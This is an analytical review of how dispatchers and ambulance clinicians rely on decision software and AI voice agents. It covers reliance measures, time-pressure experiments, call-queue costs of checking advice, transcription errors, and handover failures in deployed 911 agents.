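Suppose a dispatcher's first judgment of whether a call is an emergency differs from a program's on 30 calls. The program is right on 20 of them, and the dispatcher switches to its answer on 12 of those, so relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6. The dispatcher is right on the other 10 and keeps the correct answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. The 8 errors that the dispatcher did not correct are under-reliance, and the 3 correct answers that the dispatcher abandoned are over-reliance.

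The table compares this dispatcher with another invented one who faces the same 30 disagreements.

| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors corrected, out of 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Own correct answers kept, out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.7 | 0 |
| Overrides, out of 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 30 | 19 | 5 |

Both dispatchers overrode the program in half the cases, but A made almost four times as many correct decisions. Even A would have done slightly better by always following the program, which was right in 20 of the 30 cases. A dispatcher can therefore have two fairly good scores and still make fewer correct decisions than one who always follows the program, if the program is right in most disagreements.

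There are also too few cases here to learn much about one person. A's approximate 95% confidence intervals run from 0.39 to 0.78 for relative AI reliance and from 0.40 to 0.89 for relative self-reliance. A centre would need to combine many cases, and probably many dispatchers, before drawing conclusions.

To compute the measures, a dispatch centre has to record four things for each case:

- the person's own decision before the advice appears
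- the software's advice, including any advice that staff did not see
- the person's final decision
- the correct answer, from a source that does not depend on either of them, such as a hospital diagnosis or a cardiac arrest registry.

The decision a dispatcher would make before seeing the advice is the hardest to record. Dispatchers normally form a view gradually during the call, and making them enter it takes time that a patient may not have. Entering it could also change their behaviour, because people may become more attached to an answer once they have committed to it. Both dispatch trials avoided asking for an early decision by hiding the advice at random. That shows what staff do on average without the software, but not whether a dispatcher changed their mind in a particular case.

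Researchers can more easily ask for an initial decision when no patient is waiting. Loyola Medicine's *EMS AI research opportunity*, a recruitment notice, describes a study in which participants assess the severity of 12 real, anonymised stroke cases, see an AI model's prediction, and explain whether they would revise their assessment. This order suits both measures. But if a participant is wrong about four cases and the model is right about three of them, that person's relative AI reliance depends on only three decisions. Participants also know that their mistakes won't harm anyone.

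In vehicle assignment, the correct answer is also often unknown. If the dispatcher rejects the proposed ambulance and sends another, nobody knows when the proposed one would have arrived. The centre would have to estimate this from vehicle positions and traffic at the time.

### Automatic vehicle assignment in complex events

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) examined how ambulance dispatchers use a system that automatically assigns vehicles to medical emergencies. Dispatchers used the system less when events were more complex, and tended to choose vehicles by hand. Services often introduce such systems to help with difficult cases, so this is nearly the opposite of what they intend.

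The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size or the number of dispatchers, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. There is also little research on the question. Lee and colleagues classified five studies under dispatch support and operational decisions, and only the Swedish trial tested software with dispatchers making real decisions.

*Between Compliance and Complexity* concludes that transparency and trust are critical for this kind of software. They may well be, but distrust is not the only possible reason for a fall in use. Dispatchers might know that the software lacks important information, or have local knowledge that leads to a better choice.

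The rule that many services use to choose vehicles may leave out relevant information. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review, describes sending the closest idle vehicle as an intuitive and widespread approach. Suppose the closest idle ambulance is 30 minutes away, but another will be free in 10 minutes and could then reach the patient in 8. A program that considers only idle vehicles sends the first one, and the patient waits 12 minutes longer than necessary.

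For *Stewarding scarce response capacity* (2026), Hill, Lederman and colleagues interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about working with too few ambulances. One described weighing a drive of about 30 minutes against waiting for a nearby unit that would soon be available. Others described moving ambulances towards poorly covered areas by giving them planned assignments that they could interrupt for an emergency. A program designed to handle one patient at a time would probably treat such an ambulance as busy, or send an area's last vehicle away without accounting for the next call.

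The Swedish dispatchers valued automated functions that made dispatch faster, but wanted a person to handle some kinds of call. One mentioned psychiatric cases, suicide and assault as calls where "you may need to listen" before sending an ambulance. In these cases the dispatcher is worried that the software lacks information from the conversation, which a better map would not provide.

Dispatch staff tell each other some relevant information that never enters a computer, so a program that reads only the call records would miss it. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* examines the Welsh hub that sends specialist teams to about 15 incidents a day, out of nearly 2,000 emergency calls. A clinician and an allocator usually work 12-hour shifts there together. Most of the recorded interactions were between these two people, and many were unrequested updates.

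Missing information and local knowledge are plausible explanations for the overrides, but these accounts do not show that the dispatchers' choices were better. Hill and colleagues interviewed volunteers from a single national provider, which uses a different system from the one in *Between Compliance and Complexity*. People also tend to remember the overrides that worked. The Swedish trial is a reason for caution because staff lost accuracy by overriding the score in situations where local circumstances should not have mattered.

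It would be possible to test the three explanations against each other:

- If distrust is the cause, dispatchers who report less trust should override more often than their colleagues in equally complex events.
- If missing information is the cause, overrides should become less common when the software receives that information, such as when each busy ambulance will be free.
- If dispatchers are using local knowledge well, the vehicles they choose should arrive sooner than the proposed ones, or leave better cover for the next call.

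More than one of these could be true. If a dispatcher knows about a closed road that is missing from the software, the override involves both missing information and local knowledge. The dispatcher may also distrust the software because it has sent ambulances down closed roads before. The comparison between the two vehicles matters most for patients because it shows whether the service should discourage the overrides or improve the software.

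### What ambulance clinicians would accept

Ambulance clinicians seem open to software that helps them remember, calculate and write things down, but they are much more wary of software that tells them what to do. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 clinicians in June and July 2025 about current technology, worries about AI, and what an AI assistant should and should never do.

Most already had some experience of AI, but little of it was with patients. Nineteen mentioned using it for education, for example to create practice scenarios, and six used it for tasks related to their ambulance work, such as writing reports. Their suggestions for new tools fell into 11 groups:

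- keeping records: transcribing speech, recording when events happen, and drafting reports
- helping with procedures: tracking the steps of a protocol, calculating doses, and checking a drug and its dose before the clinician gives it
- helping with medical judgement: answering simple medical questions, discussing a case, interpreting data such as heart traces, helping to collect data such as photographs, and suggesting diagnoses.

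They rarely suggested using AI for arriving at the scene or for first contact with the patient. Hou and colleagues think that current AI would struggle to understand a new scene, and that clinicians must be fully in charge when they first meet a patient.

The clinicians' concerns help to explain these preferences. The table shows how many of the 25 raised each one.

| Concern | Clinicians |
|---|---|
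| Inaccurate or invented output | 19 |
| More mental effort or disrupted attention | 15 |
| Lack of human judgement, empathy or sense of the situation | 13 |
| Handling of sensitive patient data | 13 |
| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
| Errors from wrong or incomplete data entry | 10 |
| Over-reliance and loss of skills | 9 |
| Biased output | 9 |
| Lost connections and system failures | 7 |

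One paramedic said that AI would take all the thinking out of the job, and "then we're just bodies that move other bodies around". Another worried that colleagues would become complacent and stop using their clinical judgement. So the same tool could prompt complaints that clinicians will have to follow it against their judgement and that they will follow it too willingly.

New tools are also hard to use in practice because nearly all the equipment crews already use occupies their eyes and hands. One clinician did not want to stare at a phone and enter symptoms while talking to a patient. Spoken output could help, and many of the suggested tools could use it, but it would compete with the radio, the patient and everyone else at the scene.

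Hou and colleagues are inconsistent about when crews would want help from AI. They place 10 of the 11 suggested uses in the assessment and treatment of patients, but later write that clinicians rarely imagined AI at these stages. They propose that during the most serious emergencies AI should only collect data, without prompting anybody. That may be the right design for a cardiac arrest, but their list of suggested uses does not support it. They assigned each tool to a stage using their own expertise as well as the interviews.

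### How far to believe the interviews

The biggest weakness is that Hou and colleagues asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate. This is a reasonable way to learn what help people want, but it removes the main reason to override software. A paramedic who welcomes a perfect dose checker might switch off a real one that raises a false alarm for every third drug. The clinicians' suggestions therefore show which tasks they find burdensome, not which tools they would rely on.

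The number of people who raised a concern is also a poor guide to how they would behave. Somebody who mentions privacy may still use the tool every day, and distraction may prove unbearable on a real call even for people who never mentioned it. Almost half of the sample were basic-level emergency medical technicians, with an average of 2.4 years' experience, which means many had seen few technologies adopted and then dropped. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied perceptions of hypothetical systems, and they plan to observe real work.

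People may rely on a tool more or less than they say they would. In the Swedish trial, some dispatchers seem to have made an extra effort to see the score, yet staff still overrode it fairly often. An interview about a hypothetical tool would probably not predict both behaviours.

Interviews are more reliable for describing existing work, such as how a dispatcher keeps an area covered or why a paramedic distrusts the notes on the screen. They can help designers avoid building a tool nobody could use. The Welsh researchers also observed the work before anybody had built a tool. They identified three main decisions and concluded that the earliest was the most promising one to support unobtrusively. That conclusion still needs to be tested with working software.

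### Trust without experience

Emergency staff sometimes have to work with a person or system they have never worked with before, and have no time to build trust gradually. The trust they form in this situation is called swift trust, a concept from research on temporary human teams. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) applies it to teams of people and AI in emergencies. According to the paper, swift trust is fragile, and people base it on cues such as a teammate's role, professionalism and apparent competence.

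Ambulance crews already do something similar with each other. Some of the American clinicians get a different partner on every shift. One advised talking early in the shift about how each person likes to work, and another said crew members can take much for granted because they have had the same training. They can therefore use a new partner's certificate to judge roughly what to expect. Software has no qualification that a paramedic would recognise, so a paramedic's first impression of it may depend on its appearance, colleagues' opinions or who bought it.

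Fernando and colleagues propose to estimate people's trust in the AI while they work. Sensors would measure brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. A program would use these measurements to infer workload, stress and emotion, and would estimate trust from those. The system would then adjust its explanations. For example, a stressed user might get a short summary, and someone who reacted strongly to an unexpected action might get a clarification.

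Estimating trust from signals such as heart rate would be difficult in an emergency. A paramedic's heart may race because a child has stopped breathing, whatever the paramedic thinks of the software. Even a correct estimate of trust does not show whether that trust is justified. One of the proposed rules is particularly questionable. It says that when the AI performs badly, it should give corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover the user's trust. A correction or a switch to a fallback could help, but reassurance could make calibration worse, because the user should trust the software less when it is performing badly.

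The conceptual framework proposes a way to measure swift trust but includes no measurements. The two dispatch trials and the interviews with American crews and Swedish dispatchers did not measure swift trust either. The Swedish trial's monthly figures measure reliance on the tool, mostly among staff who already knew it.

To measure swift trust properly, researchers would have to ask staff how much they trust a system before they first use it, then record whether they accept, check or reject its output in the first few cases. They would also need to know which output was correct, and to repeat the questions after the system's first obvious mistake. An exercise with staff from several services would suit this, because many of them would be using unfamiliar software with unfamiliar colleagues.

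Crews might abandon a device after its first failure. One American clinician predicted that if a device lost its connection in the field, nobody would ever take it out again. If that is right, crews would not find out that a later version works.

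## How does time pressure change the errors people and software make together?

Time pressure can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance on software. A dispatcher with three calls waiting may accept a recommendation to save the time of checking it, or ignore it to save the time of reading it.

Laboratory experiments mostly find that people follow advice more when they are hurried. But the participants were volunteers who solved puzzles or searched images, and neither dispatch trial varied how busy the staff were. It is therefore uncertain which error is more common on real calls.

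### Following a robot out of a building

Much of the concern about over-reliance in emergencies goes back to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Each participant first watched a robot perform an ordinary task. The researchers then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and the participant chose whether to follow the robot's directions. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

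The experiment does not show that urgency caused the over-reliance on the robot, because every participant faced the alarm and there was no calm group for comparison. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment. The later paper *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites some related studies that found people's trust depends on how well a robot performs, and others that found people quickly come to trust automated systems too much. The paper also notes that people in an evacuation tend to form calm, orderly crowds and follow them. A robot might therefore have less influence on someone in a crowd than on a participant who meets it alone.

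### What happens when researchers shorten the time limit?

A better test of time pressure gives people the same task and advice but different amounts of time. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* did this with a simulated drone search, and participants under time pressure were more likely to depend on the automated aid.

Relying more on an automated aid under time pressure can be an advantage. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it would have. The paper suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

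In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two experiments in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Participants worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. When the advice appeared before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid. When the advice appeared afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people who worked alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

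Time pressure probably causes errors partly because people in a hurry look at less of the evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices uncover each X-ray image bit by bit with a mouse, which showed how much of it they had examined. Participants with 5 seconds detected threats less well than those with 10, and uncovered less of the bags that contained no threat. Ruling out a threat requires a full search, so a short time limit curtails those searches most. A dispatcher may have the same difficulty with a false warning, since rejecting it safely can take more questions than accepting it.

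The aid in this experiment was right 85% of the time but made performance worse overall. In each block of 60 images, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat. Even when people are short of time, software has to be better than they are at the task to be useful.

### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) also compared giving people advice before and after they make their own decision. Online participants used a list of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens based on the aliens' symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change.

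The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant accepted.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. For people who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, not a significant difference. However, participants who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, so the blocks without a timer were a poor comparison. If dispatchers do the same, a busy hour could affect how they handle later calls.

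The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, with or without the timer. The timer recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, but people could take longer. An inferior medicine earned half a point.

| Advice | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
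| Before the person's answer | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before the person's answer | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The timer made people who saw the advice first accept much more bad advice, but their score fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 points for people without advice. Time pressure therefore increased over-reliance and made the advice more valuable. However, the average score alone is not enough for an emergency service, because a few accepted errors could be fatal.

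Under time pressure, asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and led to about the same score, but it may help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues compared participants who relied on the AI more with those who relied on it less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who relied on it more scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Those who relied on it less scored about the same either way. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

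Asking people for a first answer may also encourage the opposite error, relying on the AI too little. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to revise their first answer after seeing the AI's usually reduced their reliance on the AI. People who have already decided and have only a few seconds left may keep their first answer.

### Does more reliance mean less checking?

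In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether both pictures showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

People changed their decision in 17.7% of cases after seeing the faces for 2 seconds, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. But with less time, they also made more initial mistakes, so they disagreed with the software more often. At least part of the increase in reliance on the software came from having more errors to correct.

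The software nearly removed the effect of time pressure on final accuracy, which was 77.6% with 2 seconds and 79.8% with 10. In every condition, people were still much less accurate than the software alone, because they rejected some of its correct decisions and accepted some of its errors.

When the software was wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 44% with a 2-second time limit and by 31% with a 10-second limit, relative to their first answers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the software made only two errors at each time limit, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version of the experiment with different faces gave a similar pattern of results, none of them significant.

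Participants switched to the software's answer much less often when they were confident in their own. When they had said they were guessing, they switched in 30% of cases where the software was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had said they were definitely sure, they switched in 6.7% of cases whether it was right or wrong. The faces had disappeared by then, so participants could not look again to check. A dispatcher can often check by asking the caller another question, but this takes time.

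### The virtual-reality drone study

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) gave 17 volunteers only 2.5 seconds to respond. The volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets showing the view from a drone flying over a dim landscape. They pressed a button to classify each object on the ground as a target or a non-target, while a marker over it turned red or blue to show the software's assessment.

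The fast aid showed the colour immediately and was right 78% of the time. The slow aid took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds longer and was right 90% of the time. The overall accuracy in the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | Fast, less accurate aid | Slow, more accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
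| Overall accuracy | about 79% | about 87% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice causes "blind compliance", but people in their study were right half the time when the advice was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, people who blindly followed wrong advice would never have been right. The study also had no condition without an aid, so we cannot tell how much of the error came from the advice and how much from the poor light.

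It is equally unclear whether the speed of the advice caused the difference, because the two aids also differed in accuracy. There is some reason to suspect speed, because people resisted errors less from the aid that was wrong more often, when they should have been warier of it. The slow aid also gave them time to form their own opinion, and some may have pressed the button before the aid's colour appeared. Researchers would have to test fast and slow advice at the same accuracy to separate the two effects.

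The sample is too small to settle the question. Each person classified about 150 objects with each aid, and the slow aid was wrong on only about 15 of them. The paper also describes the experiment in two incompatible ways, first with dim light throughout and then with blocks that alternate between low and high workload. If the second description is correct, workload could also have affected the comparison.

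Baker and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp and trained a program to infer from it whether the person was looking at a target. When the fast aid gave wrong advice, combining these inferences with the button presses of simulated groups of eight raised the groups' accuracy from 74.1% to 81.8%. The researchers make even stronger claims about brain signals, saying the results prove that such signals can protect a team from faulty software.

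The researchers formed all 24,310 possible groups of eight from the same 17 people after the experiment, so none of these groups ever worked together. The groups overlap heavily, so the paper's 11.7 million simulated decisions provide far less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would, and its very small P values are misleading. The program also selected the part of the session and the reaction times that gave the clearest brain signals. It is unclear whether this selection used the trials on which the researchers then tested the program. If it did, the result would look better than it should.

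With the slow aid, simulated groups of eight reached 100% accuracy despite wrong advice. Baker and colleagues take the gap between 74.1% and 100% as evidence that the two aids make people fail in different ways. But voting alone would produce some of that gap. If eight people are each right 61.1% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 73% of the time, whereas if each is right 50.2% of the time, voting hardly helps.

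### What checking costs other callers

In a dispatch centre, much of the time that staff spend on checking adds to the wait of callers still in the queue. In an invented example, one call-taker receives 10 calls an hour and spends an average of 4 minutes on each. The call-taker is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, a load of 2/3.

To calculate the average wait, assume that:

- calls arrive at random, independently of one another
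- handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few very long ones
- the call-taker answers callers in order, and nobody hangs up.

The standard formula for such a queue is:

average wait = handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

With 4 minutes a call, the average wait is 4 × (2/3) ÷ (1/3), or 8 minutes. If the call-taker spends one extra minute checking the software's advice on every call, the load rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The average wait then increases by 17 minutes, to 5 × (5/6) ÷ (1/6), or 25 minutes. At 6 minutes a call, the call-taker would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

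Most centres have several call-takers who share a queue, which shortens the wait considerably. The number of calls per call-taker is the same throughout the table.

| Call-takers | Calls an hour | Average wait at 4 minutes a call | Average wait at 5 minutes a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 3.2 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 13 seconds | 88 seconds |

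Even with 10 call-takers, the extra minute makes the wait about seven times as long, and 88 seconds is a long delay for someone in cardiac arrest.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every call took the same time, callers to a single call-taker would wait half as long, 4 minutes without the check and 12.5 with it. The assumption that calls arrive at random is less safe, because a major incident can prompt dozens of people to call at once, which would make the waits longer.

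Checking only some calls adds much less to the wait. If the call-taker spends the extra minute on one call in five, the average handling time is 4.2 minutes and the wait rises from 8 minutes to about 9.8. In the Copenhagen trial, most of the warnings were false, but the screens showed only about five a day, so spending a minute checking each one would hardly have affected the queue.

Software can also save time. If it shortened every call by a minute, callers to the single call-taker would wait 3 minutes instead of 8. A service therefore has to weigh the errors that a check prevents against the delay it causes other callers. Skipping the check can also add delay, since a wrong decision can lead to a second call about the same patient.

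### How a surge makes the software worse

A sudden rise in calls can rush the staff and make the software perform worse. Programs that analyse emergency calls, such as the alert in Copenhagen and the stroke model that Iversen and colleagues tested, often work from an automatic transcript, so their advice can't take account of words the transcript misses.

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Costa, Pinna and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based approach for transcribing and classifying unstructured emergency call data*, measured it on real calls to an ambulance service in southern Brazil. The best of three speech recognition models had a rate of 42.1%, and the others had 55.2% and 60.0%.

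These figures probably overstate the errors a modern system would make. The researchers adapted older models, trained mainly on English, using only about three hours of calls in Portuguese. The test covered 100 calls but only about 11 minutes of audio. The transcripts were still of some use. A second program used them to sort calls into four clearly different types of emergency and was right 73.9% of the time.

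Newer speech-to-text systems have mostly been tested on simulated speech. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, tested six systems on 99 computer-generated conversations in German, with four kinds of background noise at five volumes. Noise from crowded indoor spaces such as stations reduced performance the most, while ordinary chatter had little effect. Performance was worst when the noise was louder than the speech. A major incident in a station could therefore produce both a surge of calls and particularly poor transcripts.

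A speaker's accent or way of speaking can also affect transcription accuracy. *Decoding disparities* compared transcripts of patients talking to nurses during home visits in the United States. Every system transcribed White patients more accurately than Black patients. These were not emergency calls, and there seem to be no published error rates for callers who are crying, shouting or struggling to breathe.

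A low word error rate can also hide serious mistakes. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* explains that one system might miss many instances of "uh" and still be useful, while another misses only a few words, such as "haemorrhage", that point to a stroke. The second system would have the lower error rate. One wrong digit in an emergency call could send an ambulance to the wrong house, and *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found that systems without special training had the most trouble with digits and code words.

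Even with accurate transcription, a model trained on past calls has little relevant data for a chemical leak or a flood, where many callers describe symptoms that rarely appeared together in those calls. Software that assigns vehicles needs their current location and availability, which busy crews may report late. If an ambulance is travelling at 60 km/h, its recorded position can be 5 km out after five minutes. Faulty vehicle data contributed to the failure of London's automated dispatch system in 1992.

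Time pressure can make software wrong more often and staff more likely to accept its errors, and these two effects multiply. Suppose the software is wrong on 10% of calls on a quiet day and 20% during a surge, and staff accept wrong advice as often as the puzzle-solvers who saw the advice first, 41% of the time without time pressure and 59% with it. Staff would then accept wrong advice on about 4 calls in 100 on the quiet day and 12 in 100 during the surge, an almost threefold increase, although the software's error rate only doubled.

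Dispatchers may behave differently from puzzle-solvers, however. *Between Compliance and Complexity* found that ambulance dispatchers used automatic vehicle assignment less when events were complex. If staff also use software less during a surge, they will accept fewer of its errors but miss more of its correct advice, including any that would have saved them time.

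## What happens when software hands a caller or a task to a person?

Voice agents can relieve a busy centre of some work by answering callers who do not need a dispatcher. Callers who do need one then depend on a handover, which is the transfer of a caller, task or decision between software and a person, with the information needed to continue. A bad handover can be worse than a long wait, because a caller may describe an emergency to the software and never reach anyone who can send help.

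There is little research on handovers in dispatch centres. Most of the evidence on the voice agents in use in 2026 comes from local news and from the agencies that run them.

### The steps of a handover

When software hands a caller or a task to a person, it has to detect that it has reached its limit, alert somebody and pass on the information it has. The person then has to work out the situation again and take responsibility for it. The steps are much the same when one person hands a caller to another, as in Seattle's transfers to a nurse line. The table shows how each step could fail in an invented call to a non-emergency line about a smell of gas.

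| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | The software treats the case as routine | The agent texts the caller a link to the gas company |
| Signal it | The signal reaches nobody, or the caller joins a long queue | The caller waits behind people asking about permits |
| Pass on information | Details disappear or change | The dispatcher sees "utility problem" and no address |
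| Rebuild the picture | The person relies on a summary that is wrong or out of date | The dispatcher does not learn that a child has since fainted |
| Take responsibility | Each side assumes that the other is dealing with it | Nobody sends a crew |

The most dangerous failure is when the software doesn't detect that it has reached a limit, because none of the later steps in the handoff can happen. This failure is also the hardest to find afterwards, because the call ends without a dispatcher and the records look the same as for a caller who only wanted a telephone number.

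If a caller's details aren't passed on with the call, the caller has to repeat them. Judging by the Scottish emergency calls, asking again for the location and contact details could delay dispatch by more than half a minute. Benton County Emergency Services' *Aurelian Call Assistant* describes a software agent in Washington State that gathers the first details and gives staff a summary to review. A dispatcher should still confirm the address, since speech recognition can get digits wrong, but reading it back takes much less time than asking for everything again.

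Responsibility can be unclear even when the transfer works. When San Diego County introduced its agent, some dispatchers worried they needed the agent's permission to send a deputy, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

### Why people take over badly after monitoring

People who have only been watching an automated system often perform worse when they suddenly have to do its work, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a simulated car navigation task. Participants made decisions with different amounts of help from a program, from none to full automation. The program then failed, and they had to decide alone.

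People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They still knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris think this happened mainly because people had switched from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If so, telling staff to pay closer attention would not solve the problem, because these participants had noticed the facts.

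*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers typically needed about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 if they had been reading, but the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A system that allows only enough time for the average driver would therefore give many others too little.

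Both experiments studied driving, so we can't apply their times to dispatch. The navigation task is the closer match because it involved making decisions rather than steering. In a dispatch centre, the same problem seems most likely with automatic vehicle assignment. A dispatcher who has watched software place ambulances for an hour may know where each one is, but not why one is waiting at the edge of town. If an outage forces the centre back to manual work, the dispatcher has to take over all those decisions at once.

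The comparison works less well for a dispatcher who receives a caller from a voice agent. That dispatcher was probably busy with another call and had not been monitoring the conversation. The dispatcher mainly lacks information, and a good summary could supply much of it. The dispatcher can also question the caller, whereas a driver has to understand the road by looking at it.

A centre could test the out-of-the-loop problem in a simulated shift. Half the dispatchers would choose vehicles themselves, and the other half would watch the software do it. The centre would then switch the software off without warning and compare how quickly each group sent the next few ambulances and how soon those ambulances would have arrived.

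A dispatcher can supervise a voice agent during a quiet trial, but not during the surges in which it would be most useful, because a person can listen closely to only one conversation at a time. The agent in Lake County, Indiana, has handled as many as 300 calls at once in training, according to its maker's chief executive in CBS News's *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

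### New Orleans: repeat reports of a crash

New Orleans uses a voice agent on 911, the American emergency number, but only for repeat reports of car crashes. One crash there usually leads to 20 or more calls, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the service, says in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) that the agent answers only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of an already reported crash.

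The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Anything other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The agent tells callers who say yes that the agency knows about the crash. It asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells everyone else they may hang up.

In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, the agency's director, Karl Fasold, describes sending the call to a person as the default. This rule is cautious because the software does not have to recognise an emergency. Silence, confusion or a different problem should all send the call to a person.

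The rule's weak point is that callers can answer "yes" by mistake. A witness may hang up without mentioning that one of the cars is leaking fuel, assuming 911 already knows. Somebody reporting a second crash 150 metres away may think the agent is asking about that crash. The rule also selects callers by location before the software knows why they are calling. A person with chest pain near a crash has to answer the agent's question and then return to a queue for operators who were all busy a moment earlier.

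A much harder case for the rule came on 1 January 2025, when a driver attacked a crowd on Bourbon Street. In *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a Times-Picayune report carried by Government Technology, Fasold said that an AI agent answered the first two calls before routing them to a person, and that the incident was listed as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. The label is weak evidence of a software error, since the city's police also called the attack a fatal traffic crash in an early statement (NOPD, 2025).

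It is harder to explain why the agent answered at all. Under the published rule, somebody must already have reported a crash nearby, which does not fit well with these being the first two calls. Perhaps there had been an unrelated crash, or a responder had logged the attack before anybody phoned. In either case, a location-based rule cannot guarantee that people reporting violent crimes will always hear a human voice first, as the agency's spokesman, Jay Vise, has promised.

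The agency's own compliance team audits the agent. Vise said the team had checked every call during the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly", according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, which adds that the agency did not define "properly". Fasold gave a definition in a television interview, saying that in the first three months the agent handled the calls it should have handled and did not try to handle any others. His quotation comes second-hand from *New Orleans Becomes First US City To Deploy AI For 911 Calls*, in the newsletter The WinePress.

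That is a better definition of success than time saved, but how much it shows depends on the number of calls reviewed. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen calls, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That is about 1% for 300 calls and 0.1% for 3,000. The reviewers could also only judge what callers said, so the call from the witness who hung up without mentioning the fuel leak would have counted as a success.

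### Craighead County: trigger words

In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI agent nicknamed Lezle answers non-emergency calls. The training coordinator of Jonesboro Regional 911 told the local radio station KASU that Lezle recognises certain words, such as "fire", and can transfer the caller to a 911 dispatcher (*Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* cites a K8 News report in which a dispatcher, Terra Summers, also named "emergency" and "breathing" as trigger words.

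Callers can also reach a person in other ways. Jonesboro Right Now, a local news site, reported a police statement about a two-day trial on the non-emergency lines. The agent asks callers a series of questions and transfers them if their answers suggest they need immediate attention. During the trial, dispatchers also monitored the agent and could force a transfer.

Trigger words are quick and easy to test, but callers do not know what they are. A caller who says "My husband has gone blue and I can't wake him" or "There's smoke coming out of next door's window" uses none of the three, and would depend on the agent's questions or on a dispatcher who happened to be listening. Trigger words can also cause unnecessary transfers, for example when somebody wants a copy of a fire report. An earlier keyword system in San Diego County mistook "fireworks" for "fire", according to Motorola Solutions'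 *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*. The company sells a competing product, so it has an interest in reporting this error.

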